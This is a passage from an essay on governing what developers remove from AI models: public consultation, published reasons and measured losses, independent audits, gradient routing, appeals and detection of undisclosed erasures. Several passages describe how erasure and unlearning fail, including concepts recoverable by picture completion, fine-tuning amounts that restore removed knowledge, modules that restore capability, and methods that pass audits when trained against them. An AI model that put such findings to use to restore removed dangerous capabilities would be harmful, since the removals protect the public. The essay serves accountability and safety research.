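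The follow-up in January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked at people's reasons. It contains about 15,000 criteria that participants wrote or rated for 986 prompts. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. The researchers also made a shorter list of compatible criteria for each prompt, and the list for this prompt includes neither demand. They warn that the short lists often favour the dominant views among the participants.

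Even the formula for combining opinions involves a choice about whose views count. In the full version of *CoVal*, the weight of a criterion is its average rating, on a scale from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, the same as one that a single person wrote and rated 10. In a test with 982 people and new answers to 140 of the prompts, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer of a pair a little over 60 percent of the time, which is better than chance but far from a settled public standard.

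According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), California also consulted the public, opening an online programme to every resident in May 2026 and publishing the results in October. The best-supported themes were making AI companies liable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules on where and how people may use AI safely. One participant wanted companies to test for bias before releasing a model. People chose whether to take part, so the results may overrepresent those with strong opinions.

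None of these projects decided what to remove from a model's weights. Anthropic's experiment changed weights, but only to change behaviour, and nobody asked the participants what the model should not know. OpenAI published its survey in the same month as its report on the dangers of gpt-oss, but the survey did not cover what to filter from training data. A panel on removal would also need a different design. OpenAI's participants judged answers in isolation and did not, for example, weigh erotica against children's safety. A panel deciding whether to remove nudity would have to weigh the fake nudes that removal might prevent against the anatomical plates that would be lost.

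### Publishing the reasons and the losses

A developer can make a removal more accountable without giving up the decision, most simply by publishing what it removed and why. Stability AI's phrase "adult content" left users to guess whether underwear counted. A useful description would give borderline examples, the classifier's threshold, the harm the developer hopes to prevent, and the reason a filter would not be enough. The nested exclusions that Maiwald and colleagues used for viruses are a good model, because a critic can point to the next narrower set and ask why excluding only that set would not be enough.

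The entry should also report what else the model lost, as measured by tests on subjects close to the removed one. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. They erased subjects such as Harry Potter and guns from language models using several methods, including their own, PISCES. The table gives a two-billion-parameter model's scores after erasure as percentages of its scores before.

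| Method | Erased subject | Similar subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 |
| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 |

A developer who used ELM and published only the last column would report a loss of about a tenth, even though the model lost nearly half on similar subjects. PISCES did best in every column, but its inventors ran the comparison.

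Reports should also count refusals and wrong answers separately, because a student can tell from a refusal, but not from a wrong answer, that they need to look elsewhere. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) put benign virology questions to a model with 14 billion parameters. It originally got 34.3 percent right. After ordinary refusal training, it got 21.7 percent right and refused 48.2 percent. After RMU, an unlearning method, it got 24.7 percent right and refused none. The researchers' own method keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model and trains it to recognise what it should refuse, so it refuses fewer harmless questions than ordinary refusal training does. The method assumes that users cannot access the weights, so it is no use for an open release.

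### Checking that a removal worked

Lu and colleagues' tests showed that a model may still hold a concept that ordinary prompts no longer produce. In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar picture-completion test on erasure methods designed to withstand cleverly worded requests. Models that resisted such requests could often still complete a picture of the erased concept. The problem grew with the number of concepts erased from the same model.

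This is because most of these methods edit the part of the network that feeds the text prompt into the image. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the weights they mainly target make up 2.23 percent of the image-generating network. A developer could therefore truthfully report that no known prompt produces nudity, even though the model still has nearly everything it uses to draw it.

Deng and colleagues then designed an erasure method that uses measurements like these during training, and report that it improved audit scores 3.84-fold over the best competing method. That is promising, but a developer who trains against a test can pass it without solving the underlying problem. An independent auditor should therefore keep some tests secret from the developer.

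The auditor would need the weights before release, along with the filter, its threshold and samples of what it discarded. It would also need legal permission, of the kind British law allows, for tests that might produce child abuse images. Auditors have mostly looked for remaining dangers, but they could also ask doctors, artists and historians to write tests of what the model should still be able to do, because a developer is unlikely to think of every use that matters to these groups.

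An auditor's independence is harder to arrange than its access. A developer that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one, so a public body should appoint the auditor or at least approve the choice.

### Two versions from one training run

Publishing the reasons for a removal and what was lost doesn't help a researcher who needs the missing ability. Gradient routing could help, because it produces both a complete model and a reduced one in a single training run.

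In ordinary training, any document can alter any weight. The size of each adjustment depends on the weight's gradient, which measures how the error changes as the weight changes. Gradient routing restricts which documents alter which weights:

1. The developer sets aside a small part of the network for the restricted subject, such as virology.
2. The program computes the gradients for each document as usual.
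3. If the document has the label "virology", the program blocks or weakens the adjustments outside the set-aside part. Most of what the model learns from the document ends up inside it.
4. Other documents train the rest of the network. In some versions the set-aside part is off at this stage, so that the rest learns to work without it.
5. After training, the developer makes a copy and sets the set-aside weights to zero. Vetted users get access to the complete model, and the public gets the reduced one.

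The rule for each weight w is:

w ← w − r × m × g

Here g is the gradient, r is the size of the training steps, and m is a number the developer chooses for each combination of document and weight. The document changes the weight normally when m = 1 and not at all when m = 0. For a virology paper, m would be 1 for weights in the set-aside part and 0, or close to it, for the rest.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and tried it on a model with 700 million parameters. During training, they sent the adjustments for 20 words and word fragments, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to a small set of neurons, which they later deleted. The deletion at first damaged the whole model, raising its error on ordinary web text even more than its error on text about dangerous biology. A short round of training on ordinary text repaired most of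 the damage. The researchers then retrained the model on two examples of the dangerous biology text to see whether it would recover the removed knowledge. Its error on such text was still 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text.

The gap was almost as large when they ignored the 20 words themselves, so the deletion had removed more than those words. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption: once some neurons specialise in a subject, the model also uses them for related text that nobody labelled. Absorption means the method works even when some labels are missing, but it can also remove more than the published limits state. In another experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one position in the network. The words most closely tied to that position afterwards included Oregon, Texas and Florida. A developer who lists only the labels it used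 may therefore understate what the public version has lost.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared it with a narrow filter that discarded biology articles and a broad one that also discarded medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. At any given level of general knowledge, the routed model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model. But it took about 6 percent more computing to train to the same general performance.

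The removal was also about as durable as filtering. Attackers would have needed to fine-tune the model on 92 million tokens of biology to restore what it had lost, compared with 85 million for the narrow filter, 92 million for the broad one and 13 million for RMU. In tests on smaller models, from 8 to 64 million parameters, less of the restricted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as the models got larger.

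In the largest test so far, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) gave a model separate modules for four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 16 possible versions. A hospital could have a version with virology but without nuclear physics. Training five separately filtered models for comparison took five times as much computing. At every size tested, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching modules off gave results close to those of filtering.

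Roland and colleagues also tested what happens when half of the training data has no label, which is closer to real conditions. They measure knowledge as the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same performance. On the subjects they meant to remove, the filtered model was at 85 percent and the routed model at 60 percent. Routing therefore worked better with missing labels, but a lot of the knowledge remained. Part of the 60 percent is general language skill, which removing a subject can't take away.

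These results do not yet show that the method would work for a leading model. The researchers caution that they tested no model larger than 5 billion parameters and don't know how later fine-tuning would affect the separation. Their attackers had only about half a million tokens of text. If the unwanted knowledge overlaps heavily with useful knowledge, separating them may be impossible with any method.

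Releasing two versions also creates a new theft risk. In Roland and colleagues' model, switching a subject's module back on restores that capability without any training. If the developer publishes the rest of the weights, anyone who obtains the missing module could reassemble the complete model. The developer should therefore give vetted users access to the complete version through its own servers instead of sending them copies.

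Someone also has to vet applicants for access. A university in Boston can easily supply the paperwork, but an independent scientist in Accra may struggle to, so access could depend more on wealth and nationality than on need or trustworthiness. Published criteria and a right to challenge a refusal would reduce this problem.

Vetting users suits dual-use biology better than nudity or politics. Few people need to work with dangerous viruses, and most of them belong to institutions that already check them. Making every art student apply for permission to draw a nude would be intrusive, and a government that vetted people who wanted to read about its history would learn who they were.

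### Appeal and review

Users should be able to appeal against the removal of a capability as well as against a refusal of access to the complete version. An appeal cannot change copies that people have already downloaded, but it could get the user access to a complete version or lead to a narrower exclusion in the next release. People who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal and publish their reasons.

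They should judge the arguments and not count the complaints. The FCC's experience with indecency complaints shows how little a large total may reveal.

The procedure should also settle who carries the burden of proof. The photographer Barbara Nitke lost her challenge to American obscenity law because she could not show how much community standards varied. A user with only the reduced model has a similar problem, since they cannot show what the complete model would have done. A developer that used gradient routing has both models and could compare them in an afternoon. Once a user makes a plausible case that the reduced model lacks something valuable, the developer should have to run the comparison and publish the result.

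Each new release is a good time for the developer to reconsider which capabilities to remove. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar process for rules on behaviour, which the company revises as it learns from use and public feedback. For each removal, the developer should check whether other open models now have the capability, whether it has become easier to restore, and whether a narrower exclusion would now work.

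A removal based on taste could lapse at each release unless the developer justifies it again, so that it doesn't survive only because nobody reconsidered it. The same rule would be reckless for dangerous biology, where the developer should keep the removal in place until the evidence supports lifting it.

### Removals that nobody announced

All of this assumes that people know about the removal. A developer might not disclose it, but some removals leave traces in the weights. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that compares an edited image or video model with its public original. The program finds the words from a long list that best explain the differences, and estimates how many concepts the developer erased. It takes seconds and doesn't need to generate any pictures.

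The researchers tested the method on three image models and two video models, with up to 20 concepts erased at once. In every setting, it identified exactly which concepts had been erased for at least 90 percent of the edited copies, and usually for all of them. A developer that quietly erased a banned political symbol from a public image model therefore could not count on keeping the erasure secret, since a journalist or rival with some technical skill might discover it the same day.

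The program can identify an erased concept only if the concept is on its list of words and the original weights are available for comparison. The tests did not cover language models. If a developer filters the data before training, there is usually no public version of the model trained on the unfiltered data, so outsiders cannot detect the omission this way. A duty to disclose therefore matters most for filtering, which also lasts longer than erasure.

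Some developers may object that misusers could learn what to look for from a list of removals, and this is partly right. Deng and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows which concepts a developer erased can concentrate on recovering them. If a list named particular laboratory methods or scientific papers, it could also save someone months of searching for the right text to fine-tune on.

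The objection that disclosure helps attackers is weak for broad categories of removed capabilities. One prompt would reveal that a model cannot draw nudity, so nobody learns anything useful from its disclosure. Evo 2's developers disclosed that they had left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, but an attacker learns little from this that a biologist would not guess. When a developer has edited a public model, a capable attacker may be able to work out the list of removals even if it is secret. Secrecy would then mainly keep the list from ordinary users, who are the most likely to mistake a removal for a fault.

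A developer can also use the argument for secrecy to hide a bad removal. A government that wanted a massacre forgotten, for example, would prefer that nobody published a list of what was removed. The sensible compromise is for developers to publish every removed category, with the reasons and the measured losses, and to show the dangerous details only to auditors. A developer that wants to keep even a category's name secret should have to convince the auditor that the name alone would help an attacker.

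If a developer erases the faces of people who have asked for protection from fake nudes, it should publish only the category and the number of people, not their names, because a public list would direct abusers to them. But if the developer edits a model that is already public, someone could use a program like Deng's to recover the names from the weights. Those people would have been safer if the developer had never published the original.
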